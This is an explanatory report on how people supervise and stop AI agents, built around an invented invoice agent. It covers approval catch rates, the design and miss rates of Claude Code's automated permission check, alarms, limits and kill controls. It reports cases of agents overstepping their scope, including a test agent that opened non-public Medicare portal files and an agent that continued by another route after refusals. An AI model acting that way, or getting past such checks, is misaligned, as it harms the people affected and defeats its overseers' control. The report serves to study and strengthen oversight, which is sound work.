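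The catch rate was much higher in Yan's experiment, which had no company behind it. The 113 participants came from outside the software industry. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people asked to approve actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of those.

That figure isn't comparable with 13.6%. In Yan's simulated day, more than a third of the actions overstepped, and the participants had just answered questions about similar examples, so they had reason to be alert. Some of the oversteps were also mild. 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which plenty of users would welcome, while 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

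Neither experiment gives a catch rate for offices in general. A company that wants to know its own clerks' rate has to measure it, for example with seeded errors, which a later section covers.

The programmer Simon Willison responded the day after the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

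### How the automated check works

Claude Code can read and search files and edit the current project without going through the check. Users can also exempt narrow types of command, such as running a code formatter. The check, which is a language model, reviews everything else: other shell commands, requests to websites, outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and work that the agent hands to other agents. Claude Code ignores very broad exemptions while the check is on.

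Anthropic gives the check the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes the agent's comments and the results its tools returned. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed to it. When Anthropic tried including this material, the check got worse at spotting actions that overstepped, much as people in the beer-review experiment did worse on wrong answers that came with an explanation. The drawback of leaving it out is that if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the check can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

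The check has two stages. The first gives a bare yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. Anything it passes goes ahead. If it objects, the second stage looks at the same material again, reasons about it step by step and makes the final decision. Anthropic published these error rates for the first version:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overstepping actions missed (of 52) |
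|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 but more than doubles misses. The overstepping actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. If the refusal was a false alarm, the agent usually needs one more attempt, so the user may never notice. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if it is running unattended.

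Outside researchers found a much higher miss rate on harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The check missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because edits to project files never reach it, and these made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

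Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. They also tested the version of the check available in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given it more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. But vague instructions are common in real work, and the result suggests the check is much better at recognising danger than at guessing what a vague instruction allows.

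Anthropic said in its first description that the check doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and the company repeated this advice in August. Its testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the advice makes sense if an engineer who knows the system reviews a few important changes. That is a different job from clicking through a hundred prompts in someone else's project, and the tester study doesn't measure how well such an engineer would do.

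The automated check is spreading anyway. It became the default for Claude Code on several plans in August, and is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October Anthropic said the check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The August data cover only Claude Code, so they can't show how well the check works for emails or changes to a shared calendar.

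### When a person makes the result worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks such as creating a text or an image went better.

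People and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. A plausible reason is that people have to judge when to trust the AI, and someone who is worse at the task is usually worse at judging that too.

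Most of these experiments let a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. An approver who can only add refusals can't undo a correct block, so at worst she wastes time and stops some sound actions. Approval becomes dangerous when she can overrule the check. In one of Yan's groups, a model screened the actions first and sent all seven oversteps to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

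It would therefore be sensible to make a block harder to overrule than to add. Anthropic does this for some actions, such as sending code or passwords outside the company. The check is designed never to approve these, so users have to run the command themselves or switch to another mode.

Experience helps people catch an AI's errors, but not enough to rely on. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The suggested rating was wrong on 12 of the 40 scans in the main set. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. A real system should be wrong on fewer than 30% of scans, which might make its errors even harder to notice.

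*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed field data on 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by programming agents, covering 11,429 reviews over a period of months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code written by humans in the same projects fell over the same months.

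Yu and colleagues think habit explains this best, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code also needs fewer comments. All the agents they studied in detail received updates during the period, and they didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. Habit and better code probably both contributed.

### Asking less often, and about more at once

The figures on plans and long sessions both favour fewer, larger approval requests. But Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished task, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A few checkpoints at natural breaks in the work, such as the plan and the four o'clock batch, would keep requests few while still letting people confirm intermediate steps.

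Cutting the number of requests isn't enough. In Yan's study, participants who saw only the 10 actions the model referred to them blocked 53.9% of oversteps, no better than those who saw all 18. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

A third group in the experiment set standing rules of "always allow", "ask me" or "never" for money, messages, deletions and private data. This cut the average number of approval requests to about 11, but the group blocked only 40% of the oversteps. People had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, so a company can't tell which design protects it by asking its clerks how in control they feel.

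Software that learns from past approvals could make things worse. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline. If a clerk approved the last thirty changes to bank details only because she was busy, the invoice agent may still learn to stop asking about them.

### Getting the person's view first

In the meal experiment, making people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion reduced the damage from its wrong answers but didn't remove it.

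An approval request can hide the detail the clerk is supposed to check, though it must still show the action. Before she sees the account number that the agent wants to enter, the clerk could phone the supplier and type in the number she hears. The software then compares the two. She can't complete this step just by clicking, and she sees no suggestion that could sway her. None of the studies above tested this exact design, and it takes too long for ordinary payments. For five changes of bank details a day, however, it adds almost no work to the phone calls the clerk should be making anyway.

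### Showing what the action would do

The same command can be harmless in one software project and destructive in another. "Clean up and rebuild" might delete only temporary files or it might delete the source code, because a file in each project defines what "clean up" means. Anyone who sees only the command can't tell what it will delete.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, records what changes and shows the approver a short report. If the approver refuses, the system restores the copy. They tested it with a language model as the approver, on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless one that looked identical from the outside.

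| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also a report of the actual effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When the approver was shown the predicted effects of a command, it was safe but far too likely to block harmless commands. When shown the actual effects, it could tell the dangerous tasks from their harmless counterparts, and it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

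It is unclear whether people would benefit as much. A weaker model with the same report blocked far fewer harmless twins, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, apparently because the report led it to approve too readily. Yan's participants had a plain description of every action, including the recipient and amount, and still approved many oversteps. Showing the consequence of an action makes a good decision possible, but someone still has to compare it with what the user asked for.

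The invoice company can't take back a payment once it is sent, but it can calculate what a batch would do before releasing it. If the approval request shows "212 payments, 3 of them to accounts we have never paid before," the clerk can start by checking those 3. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests also show whether anyone can reverse the action and how.

### Making it easy to refuse

There is less evidence here, and most of it comes from interviews. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. An agent can't tell from a plain "no" whether the person objects to this step or to the whole approach, so the screen should offer a separate option for each.

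An approval request should also offer a "hold" option, because a clerk with a vague doubt may approve a payment rather than accuse a supplier of fraud. If nobody answers, the action shouldn't happen. Management can undermine these safeguards by counting how many requests each clerk clears in an hour.

### Adding a second reviewer

Two clerks who each catch 80% of wrong changes will together catch 96% if their mistakes are independent, but real reviewers' mistakes rarely are. In the tester study's table, a person and a program missed many of the same commands, and aviation researchers have found that a second crew member doesn't reliably reduce automation bias.

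A second reviewer probably helps most when they see different evidence and don't know the first reviewer's answer. One clerk could phone the supplier while the other examines the email requesting the change. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone recheck long runs of approvals by the same person, which takes less work than reviewing everything twice.

Put together, a request to change a supplier's bank details might look like this:

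| Part of the request | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Action | Change the bank account of a printing firm. The new number stays hidden for now. |
| Origin | An email that arrived this morning from an address the firm has not used before |
| Effect | Three queued payments, 18,400 euros in total, would go to the new account |
| Reversal | Possible until four o'clock, then only with the receiving bank's help |
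| Clerk's own check | Phone the firm on the number already on file and type in the account number it gives |
| Choices | Approve, hold until tomorrow, refuse this change, or refuse all changes from this sender |
| Second reviewer | A colleague who sees the email but not the clerk's answer, for changes that affect more than 10,000 euros |

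## Supervising and stopping an agent that runs without approval

The invoice agent pays most known suppliers without approval, while the clerk watches the queue. In place of her approval, the company needs limits set before the agent starts, alerts when the work is going wrong, and ways to pause the agent and undo what it has done.

### Limits set beforehand

Limits come first because they work even if nobody notices a problem. They can restrict what the agent opens or changes, how much it spends, how fast it works, and where it sends money or data.

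| Limit | Invented setting for the invoice agent | Mistake that it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Read invoices, orders and supplier records; add payments to the queue | Changing an order so that it matches a wrong invoice |
| Spending | 10,000 euros per payment, plus a weekly total for each supplier | One very large error, or the same error in instalments |
| Rate | 200 payments an hour | A fault that repeats itself before anyone reacts |
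| Destinations | Only bank accounts that a clerk has approved | A payment to a forger's account |

The rate limit is easy to overlook because speed is harmless as long as the payments are right. The agent normally pays 1,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, or 125 an hour. If a fault made every payment wrong, at the usual loss of 500 euros each, an agent without a rate limit might pay the whole day's invoices in ten minutes and put 500,000 euros at risk. With a limit of 200 payments an hour, it would put about 17,000 euros at risk in the same time.

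The company can set these limits from its own records, for example a little above the busiest hour of the past year. If the limits are too tight, the agent will keep hitting them, and someone will eventually raise them to get the work done. The bank or the payment software has to enforce the limits so the agent can't change them.

Destination limits are harder to write for an agent that does research on the web, because it has to open pages that nobody listed in advance. The company can limit the kind of action instead, for example by letting the agent read public pages but not log in or submit anything.

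The limits should be tightest around the few actions that nobody can reverse. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions, and the company couldn't see what happened to an action after the model issued it.

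### How long an intervention takes

For mistakes that fall within the limits, somebody has to step in. An overseer controls the agent only if she can finish doing so before the harm becomes permanent:

detection + understanding + decision + effect < time until irreversible harm

Suppose the agent queues a second payment for the same invoice at 14:00. The times below are invented.

| Stage | What happens | Finished at | Minutes |
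|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software flags a possible duplicate, and the clerk sees the alert after a phone call | 14:25 | 25 |
| Understanding | She opens both invoices and finds the same order number | 14:37 | 12 |
| Decision | She asks the colleague who placed the order | 14:45 | 8 |
| Effect | She cancels the payment, and the payment software confirms | 14:46 | 1 |

The intervention takes 46 minutes. The bank collects the batch at 16:00, so the clerk has more than an hour to spare. If the agent made the same mistake at 15:20, she would finish at 16:06, after the money had gone. At this pace she can't cancel a payment queued after 15:14 in time, even though the cancel button works until 16:00. The company could fix this by moving any payment queued after 15:00 to the next day's batch.

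A faster cancel button would save less than a minute, while a better alert could save more than twenty minutes. Passi and Singh found that agent developers put most of their effort into ways to intervene, but intervening is the shortest stage in this example.

The typical response time also isn't enough to plan with. If the clerk is in a long meeting and doesn't see the alert until 15:45, she finishes at 16:06 and also misses the deadline for a payment queued at 14:00. It is safer for the software to hold a suspected duplicate automatically and let her release it.

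*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, gives a general rule for when shutdown should be automatic. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If a failure takes only a few seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

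The invoice agent clearly belongs in her first group. An unnecessary pause delays some payments, most of which would have waited for the four o'clock batch anyway. Stopping an autopilot in flight is much harder, because something has to keep the aircraft stable afterward.

### Why watching is harder than it looks

One irony in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that a designer who automates as much as possible, thinking people are unreliable, still relies on them for the tasks that were too difficult to automate. One of those tasks is rescuing the system when it fails.

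Another way to supervise an agent is to watch it, but people do this badly. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The display therefore needs an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making people keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without taking them in.

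People also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it works faster and weighs more factors than they can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if a company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear what that judgement would add.

When something goes wrong, the person has to take over without knowing what led up to it. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm has no such preparation. This lengthens the understanding stage in the timeline above, just when time is short. The company can shorten that stage by listing the agent's last actions, the payments still open and the reason for the alert on the pause screen.

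Bainbridge also warns that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control. An agent can do this too. If the bank connection is failing and the agent retries each payment until it goes through, the record shows a day of successful payments. An alert on the number of retries would reveal the problem while most payments still work.

### What experiments found when automation failed

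Psychologists call the difficulty of taking over from an automated system the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". In a 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. After the program failed, slower decisions were associated with poor situation awareness, or understanding of what was going on. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less of this awareness. The most likely cause of the loss was that following the program's advice had made people passive.

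A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given stage of the work, or if it chose and carried out actions as well as gathering and analysing information. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and correlated the ranks with the outcome measured, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the outcome measure rose with each step up in automation.

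| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| How demanding people found the work | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped in routine work but made things worse when the automation failed. The result for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because the method used only ranks, the numbers measure how consistent the effects were, not how large, and in some experiments a small loss may count as much as a disastrous one.

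The drop was steepest when the automation began to choose actions instead of only analysing information. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. This result should be the most relevant to AI agents, because they always choose actions. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured how people coped after a breakdown, which is far too few to rely on the −0.90.

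*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) similarly found that people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce in advance, so they prefer to develop design principles from observations.

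In the experiments behind the −0.34, the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. An agent is more likely to keep working and make a plausible mistake, in which case the clerk doesn't know she needs to take over. The experiments may therefore understate how hard an agent is to oversee.

They do support giving the clerk some real decisions every day. The invoice agent already refers about 50 doubtful invoices to her under its more cautious instruction. Settling these herself keeps her familiar with current suppliers and orders in a way that looking at completed payments would not. The next section covers whether it also preserves her skills over the years.

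### Whether experienced users supervise better

Anthropic studied how people supervised Claude Code in ordinary work in late 2025 and early 2026, when users still had to approve actions by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off approval completely in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

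That may be right, but the rise could also have a more ordinary cause. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so she rarely needs to interrupt it. Once she switches approval off, she can stop it only by interrupting. She would then interrupt more often even if she paid no more attention than before, or somewhat less.

Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approval. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and may have worked differently from the start.

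The reasons for interrupting don't settle the matter either. In Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of these corrections may have prevented damage, but many of the interruptions were ordinary steering.

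The Decoder's article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the same figures quite differently, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The intervention rate rose by only four percentage points, but that is an 80% increase.

Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interruptions depends on both how closely the user watches and how well the agent performs, so it can't measure either one alone. To compare the two styles of supervision, Anthropic would have to count refusals and interruptions together and measure what share of harmful actions each style stopped.

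Other figures in the study give some reason for concern. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. Bainbridge thought no one could watch an uneventful display for more than half an hour. Among customers' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and both figures probably overstate human involvement.

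Based on its findings, Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The approval experiments in the last section support the first recommendation better than this study supports the second, because this study shows that users change how they supervise but not that they catch more mistakes. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test. An accountant can't run a payment to see if it works, so the same pattern may not hold for the invoice agent.

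### Alerts that people can act on

If people can't watch for long, the quality of the alerts largely determines how soon they detect a problem. Suppose an automatic check flags 80% of the invoice agent's wrong payments and 2% of the sound ones (invented figures). With ten wrong payments among 1,000 a day, the clerk gets about 28 alerts, of which eight are real. If the agent improves to two wrong payments a day, she gets about 22 alerts, of which usually one or two are real. As the agent improves, each alert is less likely to be real and so less worth reading, although the check hasn't changed.

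Bainbridge observed that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators more than it helps. The company could list individual doubtful payments for the clerk to review before four o'clock. It could keep the loud alarm for signs that the agent itself is malfunctioning, such as a sudden jump in duplicates, repeated attempts at a blocked action, or a payment rate far above normal. The alarm should also pause the agent, so that no more payments go out while the clerk investigates.

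The company has to check that the alarm works, because a lack of alerts could mean either that nothing went wrong or that the alarm is broken. It can send a fake duplicate through a test account every morning. If no alert appears within a few minutes, the agent shouldn't start.

### When losses outrun people

A fault in automated stock trading can cause large losses before people can stop it. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its software ran out of control for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US markets, reconstructed the events in a 2013 order against the firm. The software followed fixed rules and wasn't an AI agent, but an agent can also do damage faster than people can stop it.

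Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order servers and missed the eighth. When the market opened, an old function on that server started sending orders without registering that the customer orders had already been filled. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Every stage of the intervention went wrong. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't usually read them as they arrived. Technicians then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to any control that would block further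 orders.

An SEC rule from 2010 already required brokers to block orders before they reached the market if the orders would exceed preset credit or capital limits or looked like mistakes. The rule doesn't specify an emergency button. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and fined it $12 million.

Under a 2017 EU regulation, firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. They must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

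Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second on average, so even an alert after five seconds would have come more than 7,000 trades too late. Cancelling outstanding orders doesn't reverse completed trades. A limit that blocked orders automatically would have helped Knight far more than a faster human response.

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case was much slower, and detection was the main failure. In June 2026, OpenAI tested an internal model by having an agent research public spending on medicines. The agent went beyond its task and opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

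| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the access | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the case | 93 |

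Australian dates can differ by a day because of the time difference. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, dates the access to the early hours of 19 June. OpenAI found it only through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Australian side hadn't noticed anything either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the government's investigation to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

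OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as attributing the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. The minister responsible conceded that the agency could manage the inbox better, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. On 16 September, OpenAI released a new policy for publishing such incidents. It puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", but with a first notice as soon as possible.

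A better stop button would have made no difference, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. Even an alert within minutes might have come too late to keep the agent from copying the files, which can't be undone. Only an automatic stop or a limit on what the agent could reach would have prevented the copying. Late detection also caused harm of its own, because for 84 days the agency had no warning from OpenAI of a weakness that somebody else might have found, and couldn't check whether the agent had caused other damage.

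OpenAI says it has since become faster. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors tests in real time and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports his claim that this monitoring let OpenAI notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. That would be much faster than 84 days, but it is the company's own account of one case, and an alarm prevents harm only if something also stops the agent.

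At the time, OpenAI could decide whether to tell anyone. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. In November the government accepted all the recommendations of its review, including mandatory reporting. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government also plans a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and that the bill should reach parliament in 2027. The announcement set no deadline for reports and didn't define when a model counts as out of control. Both will matter, because a duty to report immediately does little if it begins only when the company discovers the problem.

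### What a stop control has to settle

The company should decide who may use the stop button before anyone needs to press it. Anyone who works with the invoice agent should be able to pause it without asking, because an unnecessary pause does little harm. Restarting it is riskier, so only a named person who knows why it was paused should be able to do that.

People sometimes switch off an automated system for their own reasons. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was present. The company should record why people pause the agent, but if it treats every unnecessary pause as a fault, the clerk will hesitate when a pause is needed.

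The control also has to work without the agent's cooperation. Withdrawing the agent's access to the payment software works even if the agent doesn't read, or misunderstands, a "stop" message typed into its chat window.

Stopping the agent still leaves its half-finished work. At any moment, the invoice agent may have payments in several states, and each needs different treatment:

| State of the payment when the agent stops | What the company should do |
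|---|---|
| The agent has planned it but not queued it | Leave it until the agent restarts |
| It is in the queue | Hold it until a clerk has checked it |
| The agent has sent it, but the bank hasn't replied | Ask the bank before trying again |
| The bank has collected it | If it was wrong, ask the bank and the recipient to return the money |

The third state is the riskiest. The agent may pay the supplier twice if it assumes the payment failed, or not at all if it assumes the payment went through. Giving each payment a unique number lets the bank recognise and reject a second attempt.

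Other agents may carry on after the first one stops. Suppose the invoice agent has asked a second agent to email suppliers about missing order numbers. Unless the stop covers that agent too, it will keep sending messages about invoices that nobody is processing. The company needs a list of every agent and scheduled job that works on the same task. Some of them should keep running, such as a program that holds payments to accounts with a fraud warning.

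The company should usually wait to undo the agent's work until somebody understands what went wrong, because a hurried repair can make the fault worse, as Knight's did when it spread the fault to seven more servers. Undoing the work can also erase good changes. If the agent wrongly changes 300 supplier addresses on Monday and a clerk corrects 20 of them on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's copy of the records would erase her corrections. The company can avoid this by storing the old and new value for each change the agent makes, and restoring the old value only where nobody has edited the record since. It can't unsend an email to a supplier, so it has to send a correction.

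Before the agent resumes, someone has to find the cause, compare the agent's records with the bank's, and decide what to do about the backlog. After a day's pause, the agent has 2,000 invoices to pay instead of 1,000, which would take ten hours at 200 payments an hour. It is better to keep that rate limit, though someone will probably suggest raising it, because this is when the company has least reason to trust the agent. The company should pay the most urgent invoices first, have a clerk check the first 50, and accept that some suppliers will be paid a day late.

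## Preparing the overseers and testing the oversight

The invoice company has decided which actions need its clerk's approval, what each request shows her and how she can stop the agent. These controls won't help much if she lacks the knowledge, time or freedom to use them. The company also has to test whether she catches mistakes, because a list of approvals looks the same whether or not she read the requests.

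### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does, or at least its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
- *Self-control*: she can stay attentive, make up her own mind and act on her decision.
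- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly.

Causal power and epistemic access cover much the same ground as Passi and Singh's four conditions. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the overseer. Someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving cars will lose concentration if nothing ever happens, however good the display is. A prejudiced person overseeing university admissions could use a working override to make the results less fair. Sterz and colleagues reached these conditions by argument rather than experiment, and they don't specify how much of each is enough.

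For the invoice clerk, knowledge means being able to do the work without the agent and knowing the agent's typical mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are better at spotting a system's errors if they have seen such errors in training. General warnings probably aren't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, includes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice.

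Managers may underestimate how much time oversight takes. Under the more cautious instruction in "Setting the goal", the agent refers 50 invoices a day, and each takes ten minutes to investigate. The daily random sample adds 50 payments at two minutes each. These invented figures add up to ten hours of work a day, not counting the time the clerk spends watching the queue. If one person has to do it all in an eight-hour day, she will have to skip or rush some of it.

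The clerk's authority must also be real. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or an objection that nobody considers. Her right to refuse a payment becomes a pseudo-option if her manager routinely releases the ones she blocks.

Finally, the overseer shouldn't gain from approving. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also oversee the fairness of the system that ranks them. If correcting an unfair ranking means inviting people who look weaker on paper, her two jobs conflict. Mitchell and colleagues would give oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approval, and drop targets that reward volume. That is difficult when the overseer is also the agent's user. The invoice company can at least make sure the employee who ordered the goods doesn't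 also approve the supplier's new bank details.

The AI Act makes deployers assign competent people to high-risk systems, but those people can only work with what the provider has built. A sensible division for the invoice agent would be:

| The clerk needs | From the provider | From the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Examples of the agent's typical errors | Practice on real invoices, with and without the agent |
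| Time | Requests that wait for her answer | A workload that fits her hours, with breaks |
| Evidence | The original documents, and a log that the agent can't edit | Access to orders, supplier records and the bank's confirmations |
| Authority | Controls that refuse, hold and stop | A written right to refuse, and a manager who respects it |
| No stake in approval | A screen that doesn't steer her towards "approve" | No targets for invoices cleared, and a separate person for risky changes |

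The law addresses the last row least. Sterz and colleagues point out that the AI Act regulates what people do and hardly mentions their intentions. A company can't order overseers to care about their work, but it can avoid making the job miserable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on design workshops and research on work, suggests that a more satisfying job could make good intentions more likely.

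### When the overseer takes the blame

An organisation can also assign a person to oversee a machine without giving her any of this, and then hold her responsible when the machine fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

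One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled the valve to shut, whether or not it had shut, and the operators took the unlit light to mean that the valve was shut. Misled by this and other readings, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

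A presidential commission found that poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room led to the operator errors that many accounts blame for the accident. It agreed that the operators' actions had made a manageable fault serious. Better-trained operators might have worked out what was happening and prevented the damage, even though the control panel didn't show the one fact they needed.

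An approval screen can do the same to the invoice clerk. Suppose it shows "bank details checked" when the agent has only opened the supplier's record. She approves the payment, the money goes to a forger, and the log records her as the approver.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Someone in a moral crumple zone gets the blame despite lacking at least one of these. Before disciplining a clerk, the company can therefore ask whether she could have stopped the payment with the screen, time and powers she had.

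### Whether naming a responsible person helps

Naming someone as responsible could make her more careful. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who have to justify their decisions will try harder to understand them, though the pressure may also cause stress. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, provides some experimental support. In a simulated flight task with an automated aid, participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

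If the clerk must write a report whenever she overrules the agent but never when she agrees with it, approving becomes the safe choice. She may then let a doubtful payment through because she can't explain her doubt well enough. The company can avoid this by asking for a short reason whether she approves or refuses when the stakes are high, and by accepting "I couldn't confirm this" as a reason to refuse.

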